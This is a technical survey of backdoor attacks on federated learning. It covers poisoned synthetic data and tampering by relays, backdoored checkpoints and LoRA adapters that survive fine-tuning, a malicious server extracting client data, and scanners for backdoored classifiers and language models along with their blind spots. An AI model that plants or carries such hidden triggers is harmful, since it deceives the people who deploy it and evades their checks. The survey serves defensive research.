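The server distils on the poisoned data after it aggregates the updates, so even if the aggregation rule removed the backdoor completely, distillation would reintroduce it.

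Pruning avoids this problem because it happens after the last round of distillation. Across the image tests, it left an ASR of 62% to 87%. Li and colleagues call it the most effective defence, which is true in seven of their eight CIFAR-10 settings. But on CIFAR-100, clipping with or without noise always did better, and in one setting it reduced the ASR to 44%. On news articles, clipping with noise reduced the ASR to between 39% and 51%, but accuracy fell by 9 to 17 points.

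### Repeated use sustains the backdoor

Li and colleagues poisoned the two stages separately to find out which use of the data matters. Their experiment had ten clients with similar CIFAR-10 data.

| Where the server used poisoned data | ASR during the 50 rounds |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model and distillation | Above 80% throughout |
| Distillation only | Took 40 rounds to reach the same level |
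| Starting model only | High at first, then fell to about 10% |

They found similar results when the clients had different architectures.

The last row shows that honest training removed most of the backdoor once nothing renewed it. Li and colleagues describe the poisoning as a one-time act. The attacker does act only once, but the server renews the backdoor in every round by reusing the same poisoned file. An ordinary backdoor can fade after its attacker leaves a federation, but this one should persist as long as the file stays in use.

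The result also suggests that the server could, with little effort, greatly reduce the harm from a poisoned starting model by distilling on a separately obtained, clean dataset. The slow rise in the middle row suggests that replacing the dataset every few rounds could also interrupt a backdoor before it becomes strong, provided the attacker does not tamper with the new queries. Li and colleagues did not test replacing the dataset partway through training.

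This conclusion is less certain for text. When Li, Wang and colleagues poisoned only the starting model, the ASR after 50 rounds was still between 94% and 99.8% on film reviews and news articles. The clients adjusted their language models in very small steps, which may have left the backdoor largely intact. On CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and tennis balls as the trigger, the ASR was 74% to 79%. That system lacked the later distillation on clean synthetic data that may have helped remove the backdoor in the ablation. An operator therefore can't count on training by honest clients to remove the backdoor from every starting model.

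Other settings mattered less. The ASR stayed above 80% even when clients trained for 2.5 times as many steps as the server spent on distillation. In the main study, it exceeded 80% once more than 10% of the examples in each non-target class were poisoned. In *Unveiling Backdoor Risks*, a 5% poisoning rate gave an ASR of about 75%, and using only a fifth of the synthetic data in each round reduced the ASR by at most 12 points.

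Raising α above 0.6 reduced the ASR from 85% to 65%. This does not fit the explanation well, because a higher α gives more weight to the poisoned labels and should strengthen the backdoor. Perhaps the clients' averaged outputs convey the backdoor better than the labels do, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

### Who could tamper with the queries?

Li and colleagues call their attacker external, but this attacker has to change the queries the server sends to the foundation model. Someone who can edit queries on the server itself could probably alter the shared model directly. A more plausible attacker controls something between the server and the foundation model's provider, such as a relay service that forwards queries to several companies' models.

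*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that sold access to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. A relay that handles unencrypted text can read and change both the query and the answer. The study found no confirmed injected content in 3,332 answers to ordinary coding and setup requests. But five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. A customer cannot tell whether the extra tokens come from hidden instructions or just from a different way of counting.

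*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study that found malicious relays in use. These relays could manipulate the actions of AI agents or steal secrets, but the study is not evidence that relays have poisoned synthetic data. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes that providers sign their answers so that customers can detect changes made on the way back. To detect the attack on synthetic data, the signature would also have to cover the query the provider received. Otherwise a relay could add instructions to the query and return the poisoned answer with a valid signature.

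An attacker might instead poison the foundation model's training and leave the queries alone, but this is difficult with standard backdoors because ordinary questions almost never include the trigger. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, planted five such backdoors in Llama 3 and found the attacker's content in at most 0.45% of its answers to ordinary questions. They then designed an attack that hides this content inside otherwise normal training answers, which raised the share to between 22% and 79%. The content was text for training other language models, so it is unclear whether the method could put triggers and false labels into a set of images.

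Studies of distillation between language models support the same conclusion. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), backdoored teachers had an ASR of about 20%, but students distilled from them on clean data stayed below 6%. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) explains that typical triggers are too rare in the distillation data for the backdoor to transfer, and that a trigger built from individually common words can overcome this. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) examined distillation data that do contain triggered prompts. For its Qwen models, the backdoored teacher was still essential for the student to acquire the backdoor, and it contributed mostly through the text it wrote.

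Tampering with the queries solves the attacker's problem with rare triggers, because the instructions determine how many examples carry the trigger and which labels they get. But the attack then requires access that few outsiders have.

### What the server could find by looking

Here the server holds all 10,000 synthetic examples and can read them, whereas the organiser in the earlier cases could not see the poisoned data. Yet none of the seven defences that Li and colleagues tested inspects the examples.

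The attack as tested would be easy to find. If the images show each class equally often, 2,800 CIFAR-10 images are labelled "airplane", and 1,800 of them (64%) show something else. Even if only 5% of the images in each non-target class were poisoned, the dataset would contain 450 poisoned images, and a random sample of 100 images would miss them all only about 1% of the time. A reviewer would still have to notice the false labels, but a frog labelled as an airplane is hard to miss. In the text tests, the trigger was a sentence about watching a film, added to the end of unrelated news articles.

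A server could also run a separately trained classifier on the synthetic images and compare its predictions with the labels. Generated images can be ambiguous, so this check would probably raise some false alarms.

A more careful attacker could make the labels look right to such a classifier. Ma and colleagues slightly altered images of deer until a clean teacher classified them as frogs, then added the trigger. The student learned the backdoor with an ASR of 99%, even when trained only on the teacher's outputs. A check that uses the same teacher would miss this, although a person would still see a deer labelled as a frog. The attacker also needs access to the teacher while making the images, but in Li and colleagues' system the teachers are the clients' models, which change every round.

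Ma and colleagues suggest checking whether the teacher's answer stays the same when an image is changed slightly, and looking for groups of similar images that share an unrelated label. They do not test these checks.

Some influences may be invisible in the data. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026) trained language models on faithful paraphrases written by a model with a favourite animal. The trained models' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even though the text didn't promote it. Evidence for this effect comes mainly from cases where the model writing the data and the model trained on it are the same, unlike a pairing of DALL-E with a small image classifier. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* found that number sequences, a similar hidden channel, transmitted knowledge of a benchmark but not a backdoor that made the model refuse requests.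 Inspecting the examples therefore still looks worthwhile for backdoors with triggers.

### Limiting the model's internal activations

*Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration* (Bi and Li, 2024) proposes a defence that doesn't require clean data or clients that look unusual. (Li is also an author of the three attack papers.) Triggers tend to produce unusually large activations, the values that a network's neurons pass to the next layer, so the defence caps each activation in four layers. For example, if a neuron normally passes on values up to 3 and a trigger raises its value to 12, a cap of 4 leaves the normal values unchanged and reduces the triggered value to 4.

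After every distillation step, the server adjusts the limits on the synthetic data to minimise

Σ [limited output − original output]² + λ · Σ ‖z‖

The first sum keeps the outputs close to those of the unlimited model. The second contains the limits z for each layer and pushes them down. The server raises λ, which tightens the limits, if they reduce accuracy on the synthetic data by less than 10 points, and lowers λ if they reduce it by more. The model's weights do not change. Clients receive the limits only when training ends, so a malicious client cannot adapt its updates to them.

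The table shows the results against poisoned synthetic data on CIFAR-10, with the same architecture at every client.

| Clients | Mix of classes | ASR, no defence | ASR, with limits | Accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Similar | 92.7% | 4.7% | 3.1 points |
| 10 | Different | 90.4% | 19.2% | 0.2 points |
| 100 | Similar | 96.3% | 11.8% | 4.1 points |
| 100 | Different | 92.9% | 19.7% | 1.8 points |

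On CIFAR-100, the ASR fell to between 2% and 14% and accuracy dropped by up to 4.7 points, a far better result than any of the older defences achieved. Without an attack, the limits reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.5 points or less, so a server could leave them on permanently.

Protection was weaker against ordinary attacks in which two of ten clients were malicious. When clients had similar data, the ASR of a trigger blended into the whole image fell only from 90% to 41%. Bi and Li tested the poisoned synthetic data only with a small pixel pattern, so a blended trigger delivered through that data might also survive better.

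Setting the limits with possibly poisoned data is a weakness in the design. On an image with the trigger, the first sum rewards the limited model for giving the same wrong answer as the original. The accuracy check has a similar problem because it counts the attacker's labels as correct. With 18% of the CIFAR-10 examples poisoned, removing the backdoor completely could lower measured accuracy by up to 18 points, and the server would then loosen the limits. The low success rates suggest that this did little harm in the experiments, but it gives the organiser another reason to clean the dataset first.

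### Later defences

Most newer defences still look for malicious clients. *SD-CSFL* (2026) uses synthetic examples to score each client's update and rejects updates that behave irregularly. When the backdoor comes from the server's own dataset, all clients share it, so it is not obvious how this score could reveal it.

*ProtegoFed* (2026) comes closer, because it looks for poisoned examples instead of malicious clients. It covers the case where honest clients train a language model on data from unreliable outside sources, and all of them hold a little poisoned data. Each client groups its examples and sends the server the centre of its main group. The method filters the clients' datasets, so a server would have to adapt it to screen its own synthetic examples.

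The CLIP-based defense in *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* adds a new opening for this attack. The server has no access to client data, so after filtering, it repairs the combined model with images generated by multimodal language models. It alters these images to imitate triggers but keeps their labels, which teaches the model to ignore such patterns. This works only if the labels are right. If an attacker tampered with the request for the images, the repair could teach the model a backdoor.

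## A pretrained checkpoint or adapter that arrives with a backdoor

A federation that downloads a pretrained model receives only its weights, where a backdoor is much harder to see than in the poisoned examples that the organiser in the last section could have read. If nobody finds the backdoor before training begins, the federation has to hope that honest clients' training will remove it. The chance of that seems to depend on how much of the model they train.

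### What training on clean data removes

No published experiment seems to have tested federated fine-tuning with adapters on a backdoored public checkpoint. In the closest federated test, described in the last section, a backdoor planted only in the starting model faded on images but survived 50 rounds on text. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that a starting model well suited to the clients' data needs only a few rounds to converge, which leaves little time for the backdoor to fade.

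Dao and colleagues tested something similar on text. Their attackers replaced the shared model with a backdoored one over 200 rounds and then left, so honest clients continued from a compromised model. The ASR stayed above 95% for the next 200 rounds, both for a model that predicts words in Reddit comments and one that classifies tweets.

The most detailed comparison comes from outside federated learning. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) fine-tuned backdoored language models on clean reviews. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a widely used kind of adapter, freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices alongside them. The trigger was either the meaningless word "mn" or a sentence about watching a film. Every model had an ASR above 95% before fine-tuning, and the table shows the ASR afterwards.

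| Model | Trigger | Film reviews, full | Film reviews, LoRA | Product reviews, full | Product reviews, LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | Word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 43.2% | 92.6% |
| BERT | Sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 27.7% | 84.2% |
| RoBERTa | Word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 46.1% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa | Sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| LLaMA | Word | 33.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| LLaMA | Sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 90.2% | 100% |

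LoRA left the backdoor almost intact. Full fine-tuning weakened it considerably in most cases, but hardly at all for LLaMA on product reviews, so it isn't a reliable defense either. On a third dataset, CoLA, the ASR stayed above 98% with both methods. That result is harder to interpret because the CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and the attacker's label, "ungrammatical", may be correct for a sentence with a stray "mn" in it.

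*Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) also found that full fine-tuning tends to remove backdoors, while methods that train few weights keep them. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), basic backdoors can survive when the user retrains only the last layer but practically disappear when the user retrains all of them.

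Newer attacks on language models are more durable than that. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), inputs of a certain length make a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions. After the model was fine-tuned to classify news, an unrelated task, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model classified news with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for a model with no backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that backdoors in models for AI agents survived fine-tuning on clean data. For agents that use tools, the clean datasets contained up to 5,000 examples.

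### Why an adapter may leave the backdoor in place

Full fine-tuning can overwrite the weights that hold a backdoor. An adapter leaves those weights as they are and can only outweigh them. Luong and Chen analyse this for a single linear layer with frozen weights W, to which LoRA adds an update ΔW multiplied by a scale s. They conclude that the correct label wins on an input with the trigger if

s > (ρ_b / ρ_e) · (σ_W / σ_Δ)

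- **σ_W and σ_Δ** are the largest singular values of the two matrices, which measure how much each can amplify an input.
- **ρ_b** is the strength of the backdoor's push towards the attacker's label, as a share of the maximum possible.
- **ρ_e** is the strength of the adapter's push towards the correct label, minus the most that the trigger can disturb it.

If σ_W is 20, σ_Δ is 0.5, ρ_b is 0.3 and ρ_e is 0.6, the scale would have to exceed 0.5 × 40 = 20, but common LoRA settings give 1 or 2. In the experiments, LoRA updates were far weaker than the pretrained weights. Raising the scale after training had no effect at first and then sharply reduced the ASR, but a scale of 128 also damaged ordinary accuracy.

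The published result contains a small error. It assumes only that the backdoor's strength is at least ρ_b, but a stronger backdoor could still succeed above the threshold. The result holds if ρ_b is the backdoor's actual strength.

Luong and Chen's remedy, RoRA, weakens the pretrained weights at random during training so that the adapter has to learn more of the task itself. It also steers the adapter away from the main directions of the pretrained weights and enlarges it afterwards. On the film and product reviews, RoRA reduced the ASR to 17% or less in the reported cases, and each training step took at most 17% longer. With the sentence trigger on CoLA, the ASR was still 60% to 75% for BERT and RoBERTa.

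The claim that adapters also preserve backdoors in a federation is an inference rather than an experimental finding. Averaging could make the problem worse, because the average of several updates is never larger than their average size, and it is smaller when they point in different directions.

Federated experiments support the inference indirectly. *PerDoor* (2022) places a backdoor in weights that change little from round to round, where it lasted 10.5 times as long on average as backdoors planted by conventional methods. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) hides the backdoor in the embeddings of rare words that do not appear in honest clients' texts. In all three papers, malicious clients planted the backdoor during training. Frozen weights do not change at all,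 so a backdoor already in them when the model is downloaded should be at least as hard to overwrite.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines backdoored adapters like those shared on public hubs, and its authors knew of no earlier study devoted to them. If a federation continues to train such an adapter, honest updates change the weights that hold the backdoor, so the backdoor may fade. If the organiser first merges the adapter into the base model and freezes the result, honest updates no longer change those weights, and this protection is lost.

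### When the server is the attacker

The attacker may also be the organiser. In *DABS* (2023), a malicious server replaces part of the shared model with a small backdoored network. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the server adds the backdoor just before release, because honest training would probably weaken one added earlier. The paper's example is a medical assistant that recommends a particular clinic when a question contains the trigger.

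To do this unnoticed, the server needs examples that resemble the clients' data. Poisoned examples written by a language model gave an ASR of 93%, but the quality of ordinary answers fell from 7.7 to 4.7 out of 10. With real client data, the ASR was 95% and the quality was 7.5. The server doesn't have the clients' data, so it reconstructs some of it from their updates. Zhu and colleagues report an ASR of nearly 100% after reconstructing 5% to 20% of the data.

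Secure aggregation is supposed to prevent a server from reading individual updates in this way. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present NeuroImprint, an attack that bypasses this protection, in *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning*. The server sends out an altered adapter, and the clients' training then writes their private examples into it.

In NeuroImprint, unlike in the earlier cases, the server attacks the clients, and the harm is leaked data instead of wrong answers. Krum, FLAME and FLTrust offer no protection because the server runs them. NeuroImprint also has no trigger and barely affects the finished model, so testing the model's answers would not reveal it.

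### How training data end up in the update

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results and adds a constant called the bias. When a single example activates a neuron, the training signal for each weight is the matching input value times some factor, and the signal for the bias is that factor alone. If the inputs are 2 and 5 and the factor is 0.1, the signals are 0.2 and 0.5 for the weights and 0.1 for the bias. Dividing the weight signals by the bias signal recovers the inputs, 2 and 5.

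When several examples activate the same neuron, their traces mix. NeuroImprint therefore spreads a client's examples over many neurons, so that ideally each neuron responds to one example and changes only once. The server then recovers the numbers that represent the example's words and uses them to look up the words.

Language models usually train with AdamW, an optimiser that combines information from many steps. A neuron that changes only once has no earlier steps to combine, but its first change under AdamW mainly reflects the direction of the training signal, not its size, so the recovered text is only approximate.

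Secure aggregation still hides each client's update, but the server can get around this by sending every client except the victim a version of the adapter in which the recording neurons almost never activate. Those clients contribute almost nothing to that part of the total, so the server sees essentially the victim's update there. Clients should be able to detect this by comparing fingerprints of the adapters they received. A server that sent everyone the same altered adapter might still recover some examples, but it would not know whose they were.

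### What the server recovered

In the main tests, ten clients held 800 examples each, and the server tried to recover all of one client's examples from a single round. The server used 2,000 recording neurons, which it set up with the help of 2,000 examples of similar text. The models were BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2-1.5B and Llama 3.2-3B, but the maths test did not include BERT. Similarity compares the meaning of the recovered and original texts, and 1 is a perfect match. SGD is a simpler optimiser than AdamW.

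| Clients' data | Recovered, SGD | Similarity, SGD | Recovered, AdamW | Similarity, AdamW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 67–77% | 0.99–1.00 | 63–75% | 0.77–0.83 |
| Encyclopedia questions | 64–75% | 0.98–1.00 | 53–77% | 0.67–0.93 |
| Medical record questions | 69–80% | 0.96–0.97 | 72–75% | 0.77–0.85 |
| Maths problems | 61–71% | 0.95–0.98 | 60–65% | 0.52–0.87 |

The abstract gives the range as 59% to 79%, but the lowest result is 53%. The share recovered is also a poor guide to the quality of the recovered text. With AdamW, a recovered passage about a singer's travels had most names and places intact but some small words garbled, as in "the Great Wall towards China". Text of that quality would be enough to expose a patient's diagnosis. At a similarity of 0.52, the average for GPT-2 on maths problems, much less of the meaning survives.

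Over 20 rounds of training GPT-2 on news, the attack changed accuracy only slightly, from 1.1 points lower to 0.7 points higher than without it, depending on how much the clients' data differed. Increasing the number of clients from 5 to 25 did not protect the victim.

Several conditions limit the attack:

- **Room to record.** It works well only with more than twice as many recording neurons as examples. For Llama 3.2, recovering 2,000 examples takes about 200 MB, a lot to add when adapters are meant to keep uploads small.
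- **Knowledge of the data.** When the server prepared the adapter with general questions and the victim held consumer health questions, it recovered 25% of the examples with SGD and 47% with AdamW.
- **The type of adapter.** The altered part has to be a full-sized adapter at the model's input. Clients can use LoRA everywhere else, but Shi and colleagues explain that LoRA loses too much information to serve as the recording layer itself. A federation that accepts only LoRA adapters would therefore block the attack in this form.
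- **One pass over the data.** Each client trained on 16 batches of 50, which covers its 800 examples exactly once. A second pass would change the same neurons again and break the condition that makes AdamW's updates readable.

An attacker may not need to run the server. In Feng and Tramèr's *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), an outsider tampers with a pretrained model once, before the victim downloads it, and never sees the updates. The outsider then reads training examples from the fine-tuned model's weights or, in simple cases, from its outputs. The attack requires full fine-tuning of a classifier, so freezing the model would obstruct it, although freezing may preserve an ordinary backdoor.

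### How far the tests of TriShield support its claims

Shi and colleagues suggest checking where an adapter comes from and looking for repeated rows of weights and unusual biases. An attacker could disguise these signs, but they expect that to make the attack less effective. Wei (2026), in *TriShield*, builds a defence against NeuroImprint around a check of this kind. It runs entirely on the client's side, in three steps:

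1. Before training, the client scans the adapter for neurons with suspicious weights and resets them.
2. It computes a few training steps on public text without changing the model. This fills the optimiser's memory, so that later updates mix public and private information.
3. After training, it estimates from public text which directions of change matter for the task, and removes the rest of the update before sending it.

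Wei claims that this reduces recovery to 0%, lowers accuracy by less than 0.3% and provably removes all information about individual examples, but the tests support only a much weaker claim.

The accuracy test used 15 private examples. Training accuracy fell from 53.3% to 46.7%, a difference of one example, so the test could not detect a loss of 0.3%. Wei labels the large-scale results as projections. They start from recovery rates attributed to Shi and colleagues for a film-review dataset and a Llama Guard model, but Shi and colleagues used neither in their study.

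The measured recovery rates are more informative, but they concern a different attack. Wei rebuilt NeuroImprint inside LoRA adapters, which Shi and colleagues call unsuitable, and the GPT-2 version had eight recording neurons instead of 2,000. TriShield reduced this version's recovery of private words from 100% to 0%, whether the client had 8 or 1,024 examples. Wei also tried five variants designed to evade the defence. The scan caught three, one failed even without a defence, and one passed the scan and was stopped only by the third step.

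The second step would probably do little against the original attack, because it changes the optimiser's memory only for neurons that the public text activates. If each text activates about one of the 2,000 recording neurons, the 32 public texts in the experiments would leave the memory for nearly all of them unchanged.

The third step relies on assumptions that the proofs do not justify. To show that it preserves accuracy, Wei assumes that everything useful in the update lies along the directions estimated from public text. To show that it protects privacy, he assumes that the recorded examples lie entirely outside those directions. In the experiments, the private data were film reviews, but the defence estimated about three directions from texts about machine learning. It kept roughly 12% of the update. A looser setting let half of the recorded examples through in one test of the evasive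 variant.

The scan is the most credible part because it checks for the kind of traces that Shi and colleagues describe in their attack. It is also fast, taking about 15 milliseconds for GPT-2.

### A pipeline with recorded data

Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, describe a more careful way to start from a pretrained model. They prepared it for a summer school in Paris in October 2026. Their system recognises ten kinds of sketch and develops in three stages:

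1. They download a small image classifier pretrained on photos from ImageNet.
2. They fine-tune the whole model centrally on 40,000 sketches, which gives an accuracy of 97.5%.
3. They freeze everything except the last layer, which ten clients then train for 50 rounds. This layer has 12,810 of the model's 970,762 weights.

A table lists which sketches each stage and each simulated attacker used. For example, the central stage uses the first 5,000 sketches of each class, and the clients' sketches all come after the first 10,000. Such a record makes mistakes visible. Perifanis and Pavlidis found that 80% of the images they used to evaluate the federated model had also been in the central training set. Comparisons between federated runs remain valid, but the reported accuracy is probably higher than the model would achieve on new sketches.

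The server also keeps 1,000 sketches from the central stage as a trusted dataset for FLTrust, which gives more weight to client updates that point in the same direction as the server's own update. In the test, malicious clients added a small white pattern to 20% of their sketches and labelled those sketches as donuts.

| Malicious clients | ASR, plain averaging | ASR, FLTrust |
| --- | --- | --- |
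| 10% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

FLTrust made the runs 6% longer and did not measurably reduce accuracy. It slowed the backdoor but did not stop it. With half of the clients malicious, the ASR rose from 3.0% to 4.0% in the last ten rounds.

Even plain averaging kept the ASR fairly low, which Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute to the frozen layers. The clients could use only features that the model already computed, and none of these had been trained to detect the trigger. Freezing may therefore make it harder for clients to add a backdoor, as well as to remove one.

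The protection is weaker against an attacker who designs the trigger to suit the frozen model. *ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests such an attack on CLIP, the image-and-text model from the section on domain skew. All clients shared an unaltered copy of CLIP and trained only prompt vectors. One malicious client among 20 optimised a trigger to make CLIP's internal features resemble those of the target class, which raised the ASR from 19.8% to 90.4%. Its updates stayed close to those of honest clients because most of the effect came from the trigger.

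The art pipeline's records cover the sketches but provide no evidence that the downloaded classifier was clean. FLTrust would not reveal a backdoor in the classifier either, because every client would have the same backdoor, as with the poisoned synthetic data.

However, the central stage retrains every layer on clean data before the freeze, which might weaken a backdoor in the layers that clients can no longer update. Perifanis and Pavlidis did not test this, and Luong and Chen's results for LLaMA suggest that such retraining would sometimes fail.

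## Inspecting a pretrained model before it is distributed

If an operator downloads a pretrained model and misses a backdoor in it before distribution, the backdoor will reach every client. The clients' training may not remove it, especially if they train only adapters. The operator has only the weights, and does not know whether a trigger exists, what it looks like or what it makes the model do.

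False alarms matter less when checking a pretrained model than when filtering clients' updates. An operator can often replace a model that was wrongly rejected, but wrongly rejecting an update may lose information from data that no other client has. A strict threshold therefore makes sense if the check can detect the backdoor at all.

### Reconstructing a trigger

A backdoor gives a classifier a shortcut, because one small change moves almost any input into the attacker's class. Wang, Yao and colleagues used this in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), which later attack papers still use as a test:

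1. For one class, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images of other classes to it.
2. The defender repeats the search for every class.
3. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, it is probably the attacker's target, and the patch approximates the trigger.

*BELT* (2023) gives the formula for the outlier score:

score = |s − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

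Here s is the size of the smallest patch. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the patch sizes from their median. The constant makes MAD comparable to a standard deviation. A score above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

Suppose the patches for five classes cover 12, 90, 100, 105 and 115 pixels. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the score is 88 / 14.8 = 5.9, and the defender rejects the model. If the attacker had used a larger trigger and the smallest patch covered 75 pixels, the score would be 1.7 and the model would pass.

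*BELT* describes a model that scores above 2 as more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, but the score does not justify that probability. If a clean model's patch sizes were independent and normally distributed, the smallest of ten would be more than two standard deviations below the average about one time in five, and the smallest of 100 about nine times in ten. An operator should set the threshold using clean models with the same number of classes.

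Even a well-chosen threshold can fail. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a backdoored CIFAR-10 model scored 0.81, lower than the clean model's 1.32. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a patch that worked almost perfectly for an unpoisoned class. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed patch for "airplane" looked like an airplane.

Searching for a small patch misses some backdoors. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that the search assumes a fixed pattern and misses triggers such as a change in an image's style. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) describe backdoors that affect only a few specific inputs and have no trigger. The edge-case backdoor should also be hard to find, because it too has no added trigger and responds to ordinary pictures of a rare kind.

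Newer methods are faster and cover more kinds of model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, in which teams submitted detectors for testing on models they had not seen. Older scanners, including Neural Cleanse, needed 50 hours on average for one object-detection model. ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds and classified 94% of 594 models correctly, compared with 61% for adapted older methods.

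Text is harder to search for triggers because words cannot change gradually. PICCOLO therefore gives every word in the vocabulary a probability of belonging to the trigger and adjusts these probabilities instead. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words. On 3,839 language classifiers, it achieved an AUC of about 0.9. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An operator checking a single model also needs a score threshold, which the AUC does not provide.

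### Classifiers trained on other models

A defender can also train many clean and backdoored models, then train a classifier to tell them apart. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) trains the classifier on the models' answers to a set of queries, and optimises the queries and the classifier together. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) feeds image classifiers a fixed set of images optimised for this purpose. Inspecting a new model is then quick, but preparing the patterns requires hundreds of trained models, according to the survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023).

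Other classifiers use only statistics of the weights, such as their averages, extremes and singular values, so they need no input data. One team in the IARPA programme achieved AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 in five of seven test rounds, which covered malware detection, text and reinforcement learning. In the other two rounds, its AUC was only 0.75 on object detection and 0.72 on the last malware test.

These classifiers are least reliable on large models, where a federation would most need them. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis gets worse as models grow, because a large model has more room for a backdoor that changes each weight only slightly. Detectors also tended to work best in the round they were built for, and several that did well on one set of image classifiers did badly on the next. An operator would therefore need reference models similar to the downloaded one, and training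 hundreds of large language models for this purpose is unrealistic.

### Analysis of internal activations

A trigger changes a model's internal activations as well as its answer. In the IARPA programme, researchers tested whether this change could reveal backdoors in 40 language models. They separately averaged the activations for inputs that set off the backdoor and for those that did not, then used the difference between the averages to classify new inputs. This simple probe had an average AUC of 0.94 at its best layer. The AUC was almost 1 when the attacker's text came right after the trigger, and 0.87 when it could come anywhere later.

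The researchers knew the triggers, but an operator would not. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which uses sparse autoencoders to separate activations into features, has the same limitation. Some features identified prompts with a trigger almost perfectly, but the experiments used fixed, known triggers that made the model switch from English to French or German.

An operator who instead looks for a part of the network that serves only the backdoor may not find one. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in processing a trigger of this kind with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The reported overlap corresponds to between three and six shared heads, depending on the model, so the backdoor partly reuses components that a clean model also needs.

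### Scanners for language models

A model that writes free text has no short list of classes to test, so BAIT, a method from the IARPA programme, reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It tries each token (word fragment) in the vocabulary as the start of a reply and checks whether the model gives its continuation unusually high probability across many different prompts. Its reported average AUC is 0.98, but it works only if the backdoor always produces the same text.

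Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a Microsoft scanner that needs the weights but no clean training data and no knowledge of the attacker's aim:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and samples 510 outputs with different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
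2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It adds each candidate to ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the normal one, while the rest of the prompt places little attention on it.
4. It flags the model if any of the ten best candidates changes the answers enough.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The table compares detection rates for the fixed-sentence backdoors. ICLScan, the third method, tests how easily a model learns a new backdoor from examples in its prompt.

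| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages cannot come from 6 or 12 models. They fit 7 and 13, so each row may include one extra model.

The scanner depends on the model repeating its trigger, and a model whose backdoor responds to a subject or tone may not do that. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. This tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step. Microsoft says in *Detecting backdoored language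 models at scale* (2026) that the scanner may also miss triggers inserted to identify a model's owner, and that the company has not tried it on models that handle images.

Detectors can also struggle with backdoors that don't work reliably. Four detectors in the IARPA programme had a perfect AUC on language models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker who can try a trigger on thousands of clients may not need it to work every time.

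*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering dangerous requests, but not the trigger. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models and tried about 24,000 tokens on about 150 prompts each, which takes about 3.6 million answers per model. The method ranked the true trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. However, the researchers had put the true trigger on the list, so the test measures how well the method ranks triggers, not whether it would find an unknown one. If the trigger were two tokens long, the same list would give about 576 million ordered pairs to test.

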